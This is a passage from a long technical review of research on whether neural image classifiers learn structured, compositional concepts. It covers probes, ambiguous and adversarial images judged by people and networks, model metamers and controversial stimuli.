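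A real network can still label new combinations correctly if it falls somewhat short of the structure the theorem requires, though. For example, if the change of shape moves the activity by (0.4, 2), the same training still gives the blue square the right colour, but by a narrower margin. The theorem rules this case out because it requires identical confidences, a condition Uselis and colleagues call an idealisation.

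### How close trained encoders come

Uselis and colleagues studied three families of pretrained encoders. CLIP and SigLIP learn to match images with text, while DINO learns from images alone. They used image collections with known attributes, such as dSprites, which shows simple shapes that vary in outline, orientation, size, colour, and horizontal and vertical position. They estimated the part of the representation that corresponds to "square" by averaging the representations of all the images with squares, and did the same for every other attribute value.

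Sums of these parts explained 40% to 60% of the variation in the representations, after rescaling to stop a few strong directions from dominating. The random baseline was 12% to 42%. The directions for different attributes were closer to the ideal, which is to be perpendicular (a cosine of 0). Their average cosine was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an encoder with random weights.

The researchers also trained readouts on 10% of the combinations and tested them on unseen ones. On all three main datasets, readouts were more accurate when the encoder's representations were closer to a sum, and the random encoder did badly on both measures. This is a correlation across encoders, so another difference between them could explain both results. The test combinations may also have been new only to the readouts, because the encoders had already trained on huge image collections that could have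 contained similar ones.

Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, withheld combinations from the encoder itself. They trained vision transformers from scratch on realistic computer-generated scenes with one or two animals against a background. Two supervised versions were at least 99.8% accurate on familiar combinations. They scored 96% and 98% on new pairs of animals, 53% and 65% on familiar animals with new textures, and almost zero on familiar animals against new backgrounds.

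The paired animals never overlapped in the image, so an encoder could handle each one separately. A background surrounds the animal and a texture covers it, so both are harder to separate from the animal. An answer also counted as correct only if every label was right, so a score near zero could mean that the network got the animal wrong, the background wrong or both.

Encoders pretrained on other images did much better, and those with the most pretraining generally did best. Brady and colleagues also improved encoders without collecting more data. They trained a second network to draw images from the encoder's representations, recombined parts of those representations into new scenes, and trained the encoder on the resulting pictures. This significantly raised accuracy on new backgrounds. As with mixup, suitable training targets improved an ordinary architecture, so the failures of encoders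 trained from scratch do not show that the architecture cannot represent the needed structure.

### Passing the test without the expected features

Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025), in *Out-of-distribution generalisation is hard*, argue that success on unseen combinations is not enough unless researchers also show that the network's features are compositional. Each of their networks received a 32 × 32 picture of a coloured object and an instruction, and had to draw the result rather than classify the image. One task was to move the object five pixels in one of two directions, and the other was to rotate it by 90 or 180 degrees.

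Shape, colour and instruction had two values each, giving eight combinations. The networks trained on four of them, a starting combination and the three that differ from it in one attribute. This matches the smallest training set in the theorem of Uselis and colleagues, although the theorem covers linear readouts, not networks that draw. Of the other four combinations, three were one change away from a training combination and one was two changes away.

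The researchers tested a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a transformer. On the movement task, all three did well on new images of the training combinations. The transformer drew about 40% of the images perfectly when the combination was one change away from those in training, while the other two drew no more than 10% perfectly. None of them drew any images perfectly when the combination was two changes away.

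When the convolutional network made errors one change away, it usually drew the right object but moved it in the wrong direction, the one it had learned for that kind of object. It had apparently tied the movement to the object's appearance. The transformer's wrong images tended to show nearly the right object, correctly moved, with a few pixels missing, added or wrongly coloured. It therefore had some partial success at recombination even where it scored zero. The study was small, with networks of about four to six million weights and little tuning of the training settings.

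Dimitriadis and Samothrakis then built a network for the movement task that copies pixels from the input to the output, with a design that favours copying whole rows and columns together. It drew every image correctly, even those two changes away. On the rotation task, where moving rows and columns intact does not help, it failed on the combination two changes away.

Because the last layer only copies pixels, the researchers could map where each output pixel came from. The pixels moved in bands of rows and columns, and never in groups that matched the objects. They conclude that a bias they had built in produced the perfect score, and that the network had not learned features for objects and actions.

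This is convincing for the movement task. Copying a row of pixels also copies any shape and colour in it, so a network can move a blue square without encoding "blue" or "square". But the map covers only the copying layer, and earlier layers could in principle contain features for objects that copying does not require.

### Scattered activity for unfamiliar concepts

Another test of structure is whether different images of one concept produce similar activity. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) tested this on ResNet-50 and the smaller MobileNetV2, two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They recorded the activity in the layer just before the output for 100 images of each concept.

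To get a typical pattern for a concept, they averaged the activity over its images and scaled the result to sum to one. They scaled the activity for each image in the same way, then measured its distance from the typical pattern with the formula Kang and colleagues applied to confidences. The distance is zero if the two patterns are identical.

Images of cats, dogs and cars stayed close to the typical pattern for their concept, and the patterns for cats and dogs were more alike than those for cats and cars. The patterns for two concepts without an ImageNet class, rangoli (a South Asian decorative art with geometric and floral designs) and microscope images, were much more scattered.

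The labels were scattered too. In ResNet-50, the most common label covered 15% of microscope images and 22% of rangoli images. In MobileNetV2, it covered 12% and 14%. The five most common labels covered 37% to 63% of the images of these two concepts, compared with 89% to 99% for cats, dogs and cars after the researchers merged closely related labels such as breeds.

The networks had no single pattern of activity for "rangoli", but their training on ImageNet never rewarded them for forming one, as it did for cats. Scattered activity is also compatible with compositional features, since a network that encodes petals, stars and colours separately should produce different patterns for a floral rangoli and a geometric one. Ponde and colleagues say that the networks may still extract useful features from these images, and they call their findings indicative because the samples were small.

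They also compared variations within a concept. Photographs of Turkish roads were consistently farther from the typical pattern for Indian roads than other photographs of Indian roads were. But photographs of standing cats were about as close to the typical pattern for sleeping cats as other photographs of sleeping cats were. Either these networks largely discard a cat's pose or this measure is too coarse to detect it.

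### Reading an attribute from a layer

A more direct way to look for an attribute is to train a linear probe, a linear model that predicts the attribute from a layer's activity. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that an accurate probe can be very weak evidence that the network represents the attribute, although researchers often rely on it.

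A linear probe can provably read almost any smooth property of the input from a sufficiently wide layer of random features, because some weighted sum of those features will approximate the property. In a simulation with two underlying attributes, linear probes were nearly perfect once a network with random weights was about 100 units wide.

They therefore also predict the layer's activations from the attributes and measure how much of the variation the attributes explain. Suppose a layer has two units that carry colour and shape, and 98 others that vary just as much for unrelated reasons. A probe can read both attributes perfectly, but the attributes explain only 2% of the layer's variation. In the simulation, at a width of 1,024, the probe was equally accurate on three networks, but the attributes explained different amounts of the variation. They explained about 20% in the random network,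 78% in a network trained to report the attributes, and 99% in one trained to do so with a penalty on large weights.

Pretrained encoders fell in between. In cartoon scenes with four people and two animals, a probe could read the twelve position coordinates from a DINOv3 encoder with an average R² of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. In one of the two drawing styles, the positions explained 21% of the layer's variation, about a third of the 61% that the best twelve directions could explain. In an untrained encoder, the positions explained a twentieth of the corresponding maximum.

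A low share may not be a defect, because a general-purpose encoder has much more to represent than these positions. In larger DINOv3 encoders, the positions could be read out better but accounted for a smaller share of the variation. The reverse measure also gives low scores to attributes that a network encodes along a curve or in the overlapping directions of superposition.

Kutluozen and colleagues also trained probes on half of the combinations of two attributes in 3D Shapes, a set of images of one simple object in a plain room, and tested them on the other half. The pretrained DINOv3 and CLIP encoders both scored 0.95, while untrained versions scored 0.96 and 0.97. In such simple pictures, the attributes are easy to read from the pixels, and random layers preserve enough of that information. A good score on new combinations may therefore not be evidence that the network learned anything.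 Pretraining did help on dSprites and MPI3D, where the attributes were harder to read. It raised DINOv3's score from 0.17 to 0.42 on dSprites and from 0.61 to 0.85 on MPI3D.

When an image contains several objects, such as a blue square and a red circle, probes for "blue" and "square" can both be right without showing which object is blue. Kutluozen and colleagues drew pairs of faces with independent features and used probes to predict the features of each face. Even with the pretrained encoder, R² stayed below about 0.45 for every feature.

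A linear probe can also miss information that is present in another form. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes work in which a nonlinear probe recovered grammatical structure from language models more accurately than linear probes did.

### Using and combining what a probe can read

A network may learn to encode an attribute that has no effect on its output. In the two-unit layer with separate directions, a network that only has to name shapes can ignore the first unit. A probe would still read colour perfectly from that unit, but changing the unit's value would never change the network's output.

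To find out whether a network uses an attribute, researchers have to change the network's internal activity and see whether its output changes. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which removing a direction that a probe could read did not change a model's behaviour. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that a probe could separate navigation problems from logic problems at every layer of Chameleon-7B, but interventions had an effect only in a limited part of the network. The probe could succeed by detecting words such as "true" and "or", even if the model did no spatial reasoning.

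A model can also encode an attribute without being able to combine changes to it. *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (Serval, 2026) studies combinations of actions rather than combinations of attributes such as colour and shape. Some actions give different results in different orders. For example, a point at position 1 ends at 5 if it doubles its distance from zero and then moves 3 to the right, but at 8 if it moves first.

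Serval tested four pretrained image encoders on photographs that had been moved, rotated or enlarged. For each action, it fitted a linear map, with a constant term, from the encoder's activity before the action to its activity after it. Chaining two maps in both orders predicts how much the order of the actions matters. A prediction scores 1 if it is exact, 0 if it is only as accurate as predicting no difference, and below 0 if it is less accurate than that.

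A probe could read the object's position, angle and size from the output of each of the four encoders with an R² of 0.95 to 0.99. Yet at these same outputs, the chained predictions for enlarging and moving all scored below zero, between −0.76 and −0.08. So attributes can be read almost perfectly from an encoder's output even when simple maps of their changes fail to combine.

The encoder only partly explains this failure. In a middle layer of DINOv2, chained maps scored −0.43, but a single map trained directly on the difference between the two orders scored 0.83, so the layer did contain information about order. When Serval fitted each action's maps on both untouched images and images that had already undergone the other action, the chained score rose to 0.65. Much of the original failure therefore came from applying the second map to activity unlike the activity it had been fitted on. Maps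 fitted to raw pixels also lost accuracy when chained, so some of the problem comes from using linear maps.

Serval tested SmolLM3, a small language model, on prompts asking which day comes a certain number of days after another. Serval fitted a map for each number of days and used it to alter activity in later layers just before the model answered. The answer moved by the intended number of days in 64% to 73% of cases, compared with 9% to 21% for maps fitted to shuffled examples. Applying the one-day map and then the two-day map produced the three-day answer in 63% to 67% of cases. A cruder edit, which moved the activity from the average pattern for one answer to the average pattern for another, worked nearly as well. The maps may therefore reflect only how the model arranges the seven possible answers, and not a general mechanism for adding days.

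## How people and classifiers judge the same ambiguous or meaningless images

A shape halfway between a 3 and a 7 has no correct label, but researchers can ask people what they see in it and compare their answers with a classifier's. A fair comparison is difficult because a classifier usually has to pick a label, while a person can say that the picture shows nothing. Researchers can also search through thousands of images for one that fools a network, but they cannot run the same search on a person.

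### Digits between two classes

Image generators can make more natural intermediates between two digits than pixel averaging does. *Examining Neural Network Behavior at the Classification Boundary* (Vlaar, 2021) used one to make pictures of one MNIST digit changing into another, and gave them to human volunteers and several kinds of network. Networks with the same accuracy on the standard test set behaved differently on these pictures. More accurate networks misclassified fewer of them, and their predictions on the pictures that people found hard varied less from one training run to the next. This consistency may not be an improvement, because if people are split over a picture, networks that all give the same answer could be less like people than networks that disagree. Vlaar leaves open how a network should behave on such pictures.

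Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*. They trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps, on MNIST digits. When generating an image, they also adjusted it at each step to make its classification ambiguous between two digits. In one version, the target was an image for which a single network split its confidence equally between the digits. In the other, it was an image that one network confidently classified as the first digit and another network confidently classified as the second.

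The diffusion model kept the images fairly natural. Without it, people could not recognise them and answered almost at random. The researchers also asked people whether each of about 20,000 generated images was a digit at all, trained a network to predict the answers, and used that network to steer and filter the final images. The study therefore covers only the parts of the decision boundary that pass near plausible digits.

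After exclusions, 246 people gave 116,715 answers for 19,943 images, or about six per image. The researchers measured how much people disagreed about an image with its entropy,

−Σⱼ pⱼ · log(pⱼ)

where pⱼ is the share of people who chose digit j. It is zero when everyone agrees. Entropy was close to zero about half the time, so people often agreed on a digit where a network was undecided or two networks disagreed. The pair of digits made a large difference. People split between the two intended digits on more than 35% of the images made to lie between 1 and 7 or between 4 and 9, but on fewer than 3% of those between 7 and 8.

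The networks also differed in how well their boundaries matched people's. When the researchers steered two networks towards different digits, people chose the digit assigned to VGG, a small convolutional network, nearly 60% of the time and the digit assigned to a fully connected network only about 30% of the time. On ordinary MNIST digits, the two networks were 98.2% and 98.3% accurate. This agrees with Vlaar's finding that test accuracy is a weak indicator of behaviour between classes.

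Before further training, VGG's uncertainty about an image was almost unrelated to how much people disagreed about it, with a rank correlation of 0.08. Fine-tuning VGG on people's answers raised the correlation to 0.74 without reducing its accuracy on ordinary digits. The 0.08 figure probably exaggerates the mismatch, because many of the images were chosen either because VGG was uncertain about them or because it was confident while another network disagreed, which partly fixed VGG's uncertainty in advance. The improvement after fine-tuning shows that an ordinary architecture can learn something close to human uncertainty when training provides targets for it, much as mixup provides targets for blends.

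Tuning all the weights could have changed the network's features, so the digit result is little evidence of what the features were like before. In a smaller experiment with animal photographs, Wei and colleagues left the CLIP image encoder unchanged and trained only a linear layer on top of it. They describe the results as consistent with those for digits, so the encoder's features apparently already contained some of the information needed to predict where people would disagree.

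People also disagreed with each other in consistent ways. Tuning a separate copy of a network on each person's answers improved the predictions for 241 of the 246 people. In a follow-up with 18 people, Wei and colleagues used these copies to make images that two particular people should read as different digits. Among the trials in which the two people did split between the intended digits, the share that split in the predicted direction was about 12% higher than for the original images. Since people don't share a single boundary that a classifier could match, we should expect it to differ somewhat from any one person.

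### From duck to rabbit

The duck–rabbit is a drawing from the 1890s that people can see as either animal. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, made a graded version with Stable Diffusion, a generator that draws pictures from text. The generator first converts a prompt into lists of numbers, and the researchers mixed those for "a duck" and "a rabbit":

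mixed prompt = (1 − α) · duck + α · rabbit

They generated 300 images, using five values of α from 0.3 to 0.7, six settings for how closely the generator follows the prompt, and ten random starting points for each combination. Nineteen people saw each image for half a second and chose "duck" or "rabbit". The researchers also ran eight ImageNet classifiers on the images, averaged each classifier's confidence over two duck classes and over three rabbit classes, and rescaled the two averages to sum to one.

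They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of "rabbit" answers as α increased. The table gives the curve's tie point, where both answers are equally likely, and its steepness at that point, for a medium and the highest setting of prompt-following. A steepness of 6 means that, near the tie point, raising α by 0.01 adds about 6 percentage points to the share of "rabbit" answers.

| Observer | Tie point, medium | Steepness, medium | Tie point, highest | Steepness, highest |
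|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.480 | 6.4 | 0.485 | 6.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.419 | 7.9 | 0.436 | 8.6 |
| Vision transformer | 0.455 | 8.5 | 0.445 | 9.0 |
| AlexNet | 0.418 | 7.2 | 0.464 | 3.9 |

The classifiers' answers changed smoothly from duck to rabbit, as people's did, but they switched to "rabbit" earlier and usually more sharply. AlexNet was the exception, with a much flatter curve than people's at the highest settings. The earlier switch did not come from a general failure on generated animals, since seven of the classifiers got all 120 pictures made from the pure prompts right and AlexNet got 119.

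People's tie point was closer than the classifiers' to the midpoint of the prompt mixture, but that doesn't make people more correct, because there is no reason to treat the midpoint as the true boundary between ducks and rabbits. The classifiers' shift could come from their training or from something about the generated pictures. The available labels may also contribute, since both duck classes are particular kinds of duck.

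The differences were weaker when Hu and colleagues repeated the study with elephants and rabbits. Apart from AlexNet, which leaned towards "elephant", the classifiers had tie points between 0.44 and 0.52, compared with 0.48 to 0.53 for people. At the highest setting, five of the eight classifiers had flatter curves than people. The steepness figures in both experiments may be unreliable, because many of the reported confidence intervals lie entirely below their averages. Where classifiers had steeper curves than people, this could be due to people's fatigue or inconsistency, or to a difference in how people and classifiers process the pictures.

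These smooth transitions look very different from the broken-up maps that Somepalli and colleagues drew on planes between photographs. One likely reason is that the generator produces recognisable animals all the way along, while a plane between photographs consists mostly of double exposures. The method would also hide some erratic behaviour. It discards every label except the duck and rabbit classes, so a classifier could have put most of its confidence in "teapot" without changing the curve. It also averages over ten pictures at each step, which smooths out odd answers to individual pictures.

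### Guessing the machine's label

Nguyen and colleagues evolved images that networks label with high confidence, and researchers often describe these images as meaningless to people. Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested this in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. They told people that a machine had given each image a surprising label and asked them to guess the label. Separate groups of about 200 people saw evolved patterns, static, and objects or digits altered to change a network's answer.

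Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the share of people who agreed with the machine more often than chance. This share was above 80% in every experiment. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate the average share of images on which a person agreed with the machine. The table shows both measures.

| Images and choice | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
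|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Static, eight images to match to a label | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine other digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch, two labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
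| 3D objects with altered surfaces, two labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

In the experiment with 48 labels, a person counted as agreeing with the machine if they chose its label for at least two of the 48 images, and half of those who matched it on exactly one also counted. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of participants guessing at random would count as agreeing. None of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels agreed with the machine on half or more of the images.

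If people knew the machine's label for some images and guessed at random for the rest, the two-label result would mean that they knew about 48% of the labels, while the 48-label result would mean that they knew only about 8%. The difference would make sense if people can often rule out a random label without being able to pick the right one. For example, an orange-yellow blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel, but it also looks like many other things.

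Agreement also varied a lot from image to image. The pattern labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chainlink fence, and most people agreed with that label. For 21 of the 48 patterns, agreement was at or below chance. When people could choose any of the 48 labels, the machine's label was the most popular answer for only about a quarter of the patterns. Zhou and Firestone found that it was among the five most popular for 63%, compared with about 10% expected by chance. People gave similar answers when they were simply asked what the picture was, so the agreement did not depend on trying to think like a machine.

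Dujmović and colleagues then ran new experiments to test how much the result depended on the choice of labels and images. In one, 200 people labelled ten of the evolved patterns, choosing from four options each time. They chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the other three options were random, and 28.5% of the time when those options shared some visible feature with the pattern. Chance would give 25%. For example, a glowing orange curve that the network labelled "volcano" came with the alternatives "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The network had over 99% confidence in its label, even though these three and nearly a thousand others were available to it.

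Changing the images had an even larger effect. The evolutionary search produced five patterns for each class, and Dujmović and colleagues compared the ones people judged most and least like the class. People agreed with the network well above chance on the best patterns and below chance on the worst, although the network was equally confident in both. If the network had learned a human-like idea of a penguin, one would expect every image it confidently labels a penguin to look at least a little like one.

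The researchers also generated new static images that AlexNet or ResNet-18 labelled confidently, and asked people which of three such images contained a given object. People's choices agreed with the classifier's labels only at chance, and agreement was not significantly above chance for any single image. Agreement had been higher for the earlier static images, perhaps because many of them contained a faint object-like blob near the centre.

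People may disagree with a network about an image made to fool it because the image exploits a quirk that other networks don't share. To address this possibility, Dujmović and colleagues also used 20 images that ten different networks labelled confidently and mostly in the same way. Two networks picked at random agreed on more than 90% of these images, but a network and a person agreed on only about 10% when the alternative labels shared features with the image. People agreed with each other more often than with the networks, so their answers were not just random guesses.

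Both teams' findings can be true. People's guesses are reliably related to the machine's labels, because the images often contain a colour or texture typical of the class. Those features only narrow down the options for people, but they are enough for the network to assign a label with near-certainty. Zhou and Firestone suggest that the network's label may mean only that the pattern looks like a bagel, not that it is one. A person can say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is a dog, but a classifier gives the same kind of answer in either case. This explains the label better than it explains the 99% confidence, which the search had selected for.

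### Small changes that switch people's answers

Researchers cannot attack human vision the way they attack networks, because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answer with respect to the pixels. The closest alternative is to design a change to an image using a network and hope that it also affects people. Changes designed on networks with ordinary training mostly do not carry over. Dujmović and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people's accuracy fell by less than 10% when they saw altered photographs for around 70 milliseconds.

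In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered photographs from nine groups of animals, such as dogs, birds and crabs, using either an ordinary ResNet-50 or one of three adversarially trained versions. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of the nine groups.

Each image had 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1, and the changes had a length of up to 30. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and the researchers estimate that random noise of length 30 does not disturb people's recognition. People nearly always still reported the original animal when changes of that length were designed with the ordinary network, but about 90% of their answers were wrong when the changes were designed with a suitable adversarially trained network.

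The researchers could also steer people toward seeing a particular animal instead. People picked the target animal 60% of the time, where chance is 11%. Blending in a photograph of that animal by the same amount had no such effect. Longer viewing, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference, so the result does not depend on brief viewing. The method also worked when the starting image was static. People then chose the target 70% of the time, although many of those pictures were unconvincing and people had to choose one of the nine animals.

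Gaziv and colleagues use the term "wormholes" for small changes to an image that lead people to put it in a different category. For people, as for networks, two images in different categories can be much closer together than two photographs typically are. As in attacks on networks, many coordinated pixel changes can add up, in this case to a new outline or texture.

The changes that swayed people were still much larger than those that are enough to change an ordinary classifier's label. A change of length 30 is 23% of the typical distance between two photographs. Spread evenly, it alters each pixel value by about 20 grey levels out of 255, which is easy to see. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Paiton and colleagues measured nearly always changed its label within a length of 0.25, about 1% of the typical distance between CIFAR-10 images. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ.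 It also probably overstates the gap, because the search for changes that sway people relied on a network that only approximates human vision, and it may have missed smaller ones.

People's new answers may not be mistakes. Altering a dog photograph in this way can give it visible features of a bird, so "bird" may be a reasonable description of it, unlike a network's wrong label for a standard adversarial example.

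Gaziv and colleagues designed the image changes on a network rather than on people. To make the comparison as fair as possible, they tested the changes on a second network with the same training but a different random seed. People needed changes about twice as large as that network did for the same effect, so adversarial training had closed most of the gap between people and networks, at least for this architecture and these nine categories. But the network with the strongest adversarial training produced less efficient changes than the one with medium training.

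The experiment also helps answer an objection that Zhou and Firestone raise to comparisons of this kind. People may ignore the changes in a classic adversarial photograph only because their eyes cannot detect them, and some changes are too small to alter any pixel on a screen. If so, people's responses reveal nothing about how they recognise objects. But the ordinary network's changes had little effect on people even at length 30, where the changes were visible, so people evidently did not treat those patterns as relevant to which animal was in the picture.

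### Different images with the same hidden activity

Model metamers extend the comparison from the classifier's output to its hidden layers. Metamers are physically different images that produce the same response in some system, just as two different mixtures of light can look like the same colour. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for a network and tested whether people could recognise them.

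They start with a natural photograph and record the activity a it produces in a chosen layer. They then take random noise and adjust its pixels by gradient descent to reduce

‖a′ − a‖ / ‖a‖

where a′ is the activity that the adjusted noise produces. Once the two match closely, every later layer also receives the same information, and the network gives the same label to both. If the network ignores only the differences that people ignore, such as a change of lighting, the finished image should still look like the object in the photograph.

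People chose one of 16 categories for each metamer. They could usually recognise the object in metamers made from early layers, but they did worse with later layers, and their answers were close to chance for the last layers of ten standard vision networks. Many of those images looked like noise. People's errors also had no detectable pattern, whereas the colour or texture of the evolved images had at least narrowed down the options. Recognition declined in the same way for metamers from networks trained without labels, and from speech networks trained to identify one of 793 words.

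Some of this follows from the size of the layers. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, give a simple count of the freedom that a layer leaves. If the input has d values and the layer responds to small changes in only r independent directions, then there are

d − r

directions in which a tiny change leaves its activity unaltered. ResNet-50's last hidden layer has 2,048 units, so for an image of 150,528 values there are at least 148,480 such directions. Gradient descent from noise can therefore match the layer while leaving most of the noise in place. Any system that compresses an image this much will have metamers, presumably including the human visual system.

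The network's metamers include images people cannot recognise. The human visual system may discard a great deal of information, but by definition it does not confuse a recognisable dog with an unrecognisable image when the task is to name the animal. Feather and colleagues also tried other ways of adjusting the noise, and people's recognition remained poor. A network's late layers can thus respond to meaningless noise with the same activity as to a photograph of a dog. The forced choice in the output layer cannot explain this, because the match occurs before the network assigns a label.

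The metamer result is still about unusual inputs. As with superposition, a layer could encode natural photographs in an orderly way and yet respond identically to a photograph and a strange image it would never receive in practice. Metamers therefore show that people and networks are insensitive to different changes in an image, but they don't show that the network's features for dogs are disorganised.

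Much of what a network ignores is specific to that network. Feather and colleagues found that other networks often could not recognise a network's late-layer metamers, and that when they could, people tended to recognise them too. Changes to training and architecture made metamers easier for people to recognise, and adversarial training helped most, but people still found every tested network's late-layer metamers much harder to recognise than photographs. A network's resistance to adversarial examples did not reliably predict how recognisable its metamers were, so the two tests detect at least partly different problems.

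If the peculiarities differ between networks, matching activations in several networks at once should remove them. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), Lukas, Mueller and colleagues adjusted each image for ten steps on one network, then ten on the next, cycling through the networks for 40,000 steps in total. The metamers for late layers became recognisable when they used four ordinary convolutional networks, and looked almost like reconstructions of the original photograph when they used adversarially trained ones.

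Transformers did not follow this pattern. Metamers for four ordinary transformers were neither natural nor recognisable, and those for adversarially trained transformers looked natural but scored poorly for recognition. Lukas and colleagues measured recognition with other classifiers and judged appearance partly with automatic image measures, so the result still needs to be tested on people. Using several networks might also help simply because matching four sets of activity constrains the image more than matching one. The image then has to resemble the photograph more closely, even if the networks have no representation of the object in common.

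Still, the convolutional result fits the disagreements between training runs. The labels and photographs don't fully determine what a network should ignore, so different networks learn to ignore different things. What the networks have in common is closer to what people see.

### When neither side has to choose

Unlike a person, an ordinary classifier cannot indicate that an image contains only noise. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) removed this difference by replacing softmax with a separate probability for each class, so that a network's output could indicate several digits in an image or none. People also rated each digit's probability separately, on a five-point scale from 0 to 100%.

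They also had a different way of choosing images. A controversial stimulus is an image that two networks label differently. To make one, the researchers start from noise and adjust the pixels to increase

min{ pA(7), 1 − pA(3), pB(3), 1 − pB(7) }

where pA(7) is network A's probability that the image contains a 7, and so on. The score is high only if A reports a 7 and no 3 while B reports a 3 and no 7. People cannot agree with both networks, so their ratings always count against at least one of them. The researchers need no assumption about the right answer.

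Golan and colleagues compared how nine models and 30 people classified 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. When both networks in a pair had ordinary training, people usually saw nothing recognizable in the controversial images. Both networks still classified them as digits, even though "no digit" was a possible output. This still happened after extra training on pictures that were not digits.

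A generative model predicted people's ratings best. It learns what images of each digit look like, and classifies a new image by how well its model of each digit accounts for that image. When the generative model and an ordinary classifier labeled a controversial image differently, the image nearly always showed a digit that people could read, and people agreed with the generative model's label.

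This approach did not scale to CIFAR-10 photographs, so for those the researchers included a hybrid model that learns both to label images and to estimate how likely an image is. Across all the images, the hybrid predicted the ratings of 60 people better than the six other models. Two adversarially trained networks came next, and on the controversial images alone they did about as well as the hybrid. One of the ordinary classifiers had the same architecture as the hybrid but did much worse. But the hybrid also adjusted each image slightly before labelling it, so the training objective may not explain the whole difference.

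No model predicted people's judgments as well as other people did. The models also ranked differently on ordinary images, where classifiers with standard training did best for both digits and photographs. A network can therefore be the best match to people on familiar images but a poor match on others. The controversial images were deliberately extreme, so they show that such mismatches exist but not how common they are.

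Ordinary classifiers report objects where people see none, and this is a real difference, since it remained when both could decline to answer. Classifiers are also more sensitive to small changes, although adversarial training can reduce this difference to roughly a factor of two in the comparison by Gaziv and colleagues. There is much weaker evidence that people and classifiers place the boundary between natural-looking categories differently. The shift was small for elephants and rabbits, people disagree with each other, and a network can learn to predict their disagreements from examples.

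Most of the remaining differences between people and classifiers shrink when the training changes and the architecture stays the same. The differences therefore suggest that learning to separate labelled photographs does not by itself teach a network which features people rely on. They are poor evidence that neural classifiers in general cannot represent categories as people do. The metamers come closest to evidence about representations, because the mismatch appears in the hidden layers and no tested change to a single network has removed it.

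## Can erratic outputs show a lack of understanding?

It is easy to go straight from a classifier's strange outputs to the conclusion that it doesn't understand its categories. Written out, the argument is:

1. The classifier's outputs are erratic on off-distribution inputs.
2. A system with structured concepts would not give erratic outputs there.
3. Therefore, the classifier lacks structured concepts.

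The conclusion follows if both premises are true. A structured concept here means an organised, reusable representation of a category and its attributes. A network without such a concept of a cat presumably does not understand cats, though understanding them may require more than the concept.

Premise 2 is false as a general rule. Networks with superposition can store features in consistent, known directions and still give wrong answers after small changes to the input. People presumably have structured concepts of animals, yet a fairly small change to a photograph can make them see a different animal. A disorganised network can also produce good outputs, as the one in the Picbreeder comparison did when it drew a skull that looked identical to the original.

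A weaker version of the argument might survive, in which erratic outputs only make it more likely that a network lacks structure. How much more likely depends on how often each kind of network gives such outputs:

odds of no structure afterwards = odds before × P(erratic | no structure) / P(erratic | structure)

Suppose that half of all networks are disorganised, and that 99% of disorganised networks and 90% of organised ones give erratic outputs. Seeing such outputs then raises the probability that a network is disorganised from 50% to only 52%. If just 10% of organised networks gave them, the probability would rise to 91%. Nobody knows the real percentages, because researchers have no reliable measure of how organised an image classifier is. To argue that erratic outputs show a lack of understanding, researchers need evidence that structured concepts usually prevent such outputs, and collecting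 more erratic outputs cannot provide it.

### Whether a correct answer exists

Premise 1 is hard to assess when an input has no correct label. Whether a label is correct depends on something such as the object in front of the camera, the digit a writer intended, or a rule that defines the classes. An altered photograph of a panda still has a correct label because the camera photographed a panda. A pixel-by-pixel average of a frog image and a bird image has no comparable basis for a correct label, so a classifier that labels it "frog" has not made a mistake in the ordinary sense.

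A network's answers on a series of mixtures of two images can be more or less orderly. On the line from a frog to a bird, the label has to change at least once. If it goes from "frog" to "ship", back to "frog", then to "deer" and "bird", it changes four times, three more than necessary. Counting the extra changes doesn't require a correct answer for any of the mixtures. But the count measures only how simple the boundary is, and a network with random weights can have a simple boundary too.

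Adversarial errors support premise 1 better, especially on a task with a known rule. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) used an artificial visual task with such a rule and trained in conditions that approximated unlimited data. Errors on ordinary test images tended to lie near the true boundary between the classes, where the images also looked harder for a person to classify, while adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere. The adversarial errors are plainly wrong outputs, and a shortage of training examples is unlikely to explain them, but they do not show what the network's hidden layers encoded.

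### The case from false structures

*What do AI algorithms actually learn?* (Thesing, Antun and Hansen, 2019) makes the best case for the argument, because it explains why a classifier might be accurate on familiar images yet fail on slightly altered ones. It describes a person learning the word for "fire truck" in an unknown language. Every picture of a fire truck she sees has a small horizontal blue line in the corner, and no other picture does. She might conclude that the word means "horizontal blue line", "blue line" or just "line". Any of these meanings would give her a perfect score on test pictures made in the same way. But erasing the line would change her answer, and if she had learned "horizontal blue line", so would tilting or recolouring it.

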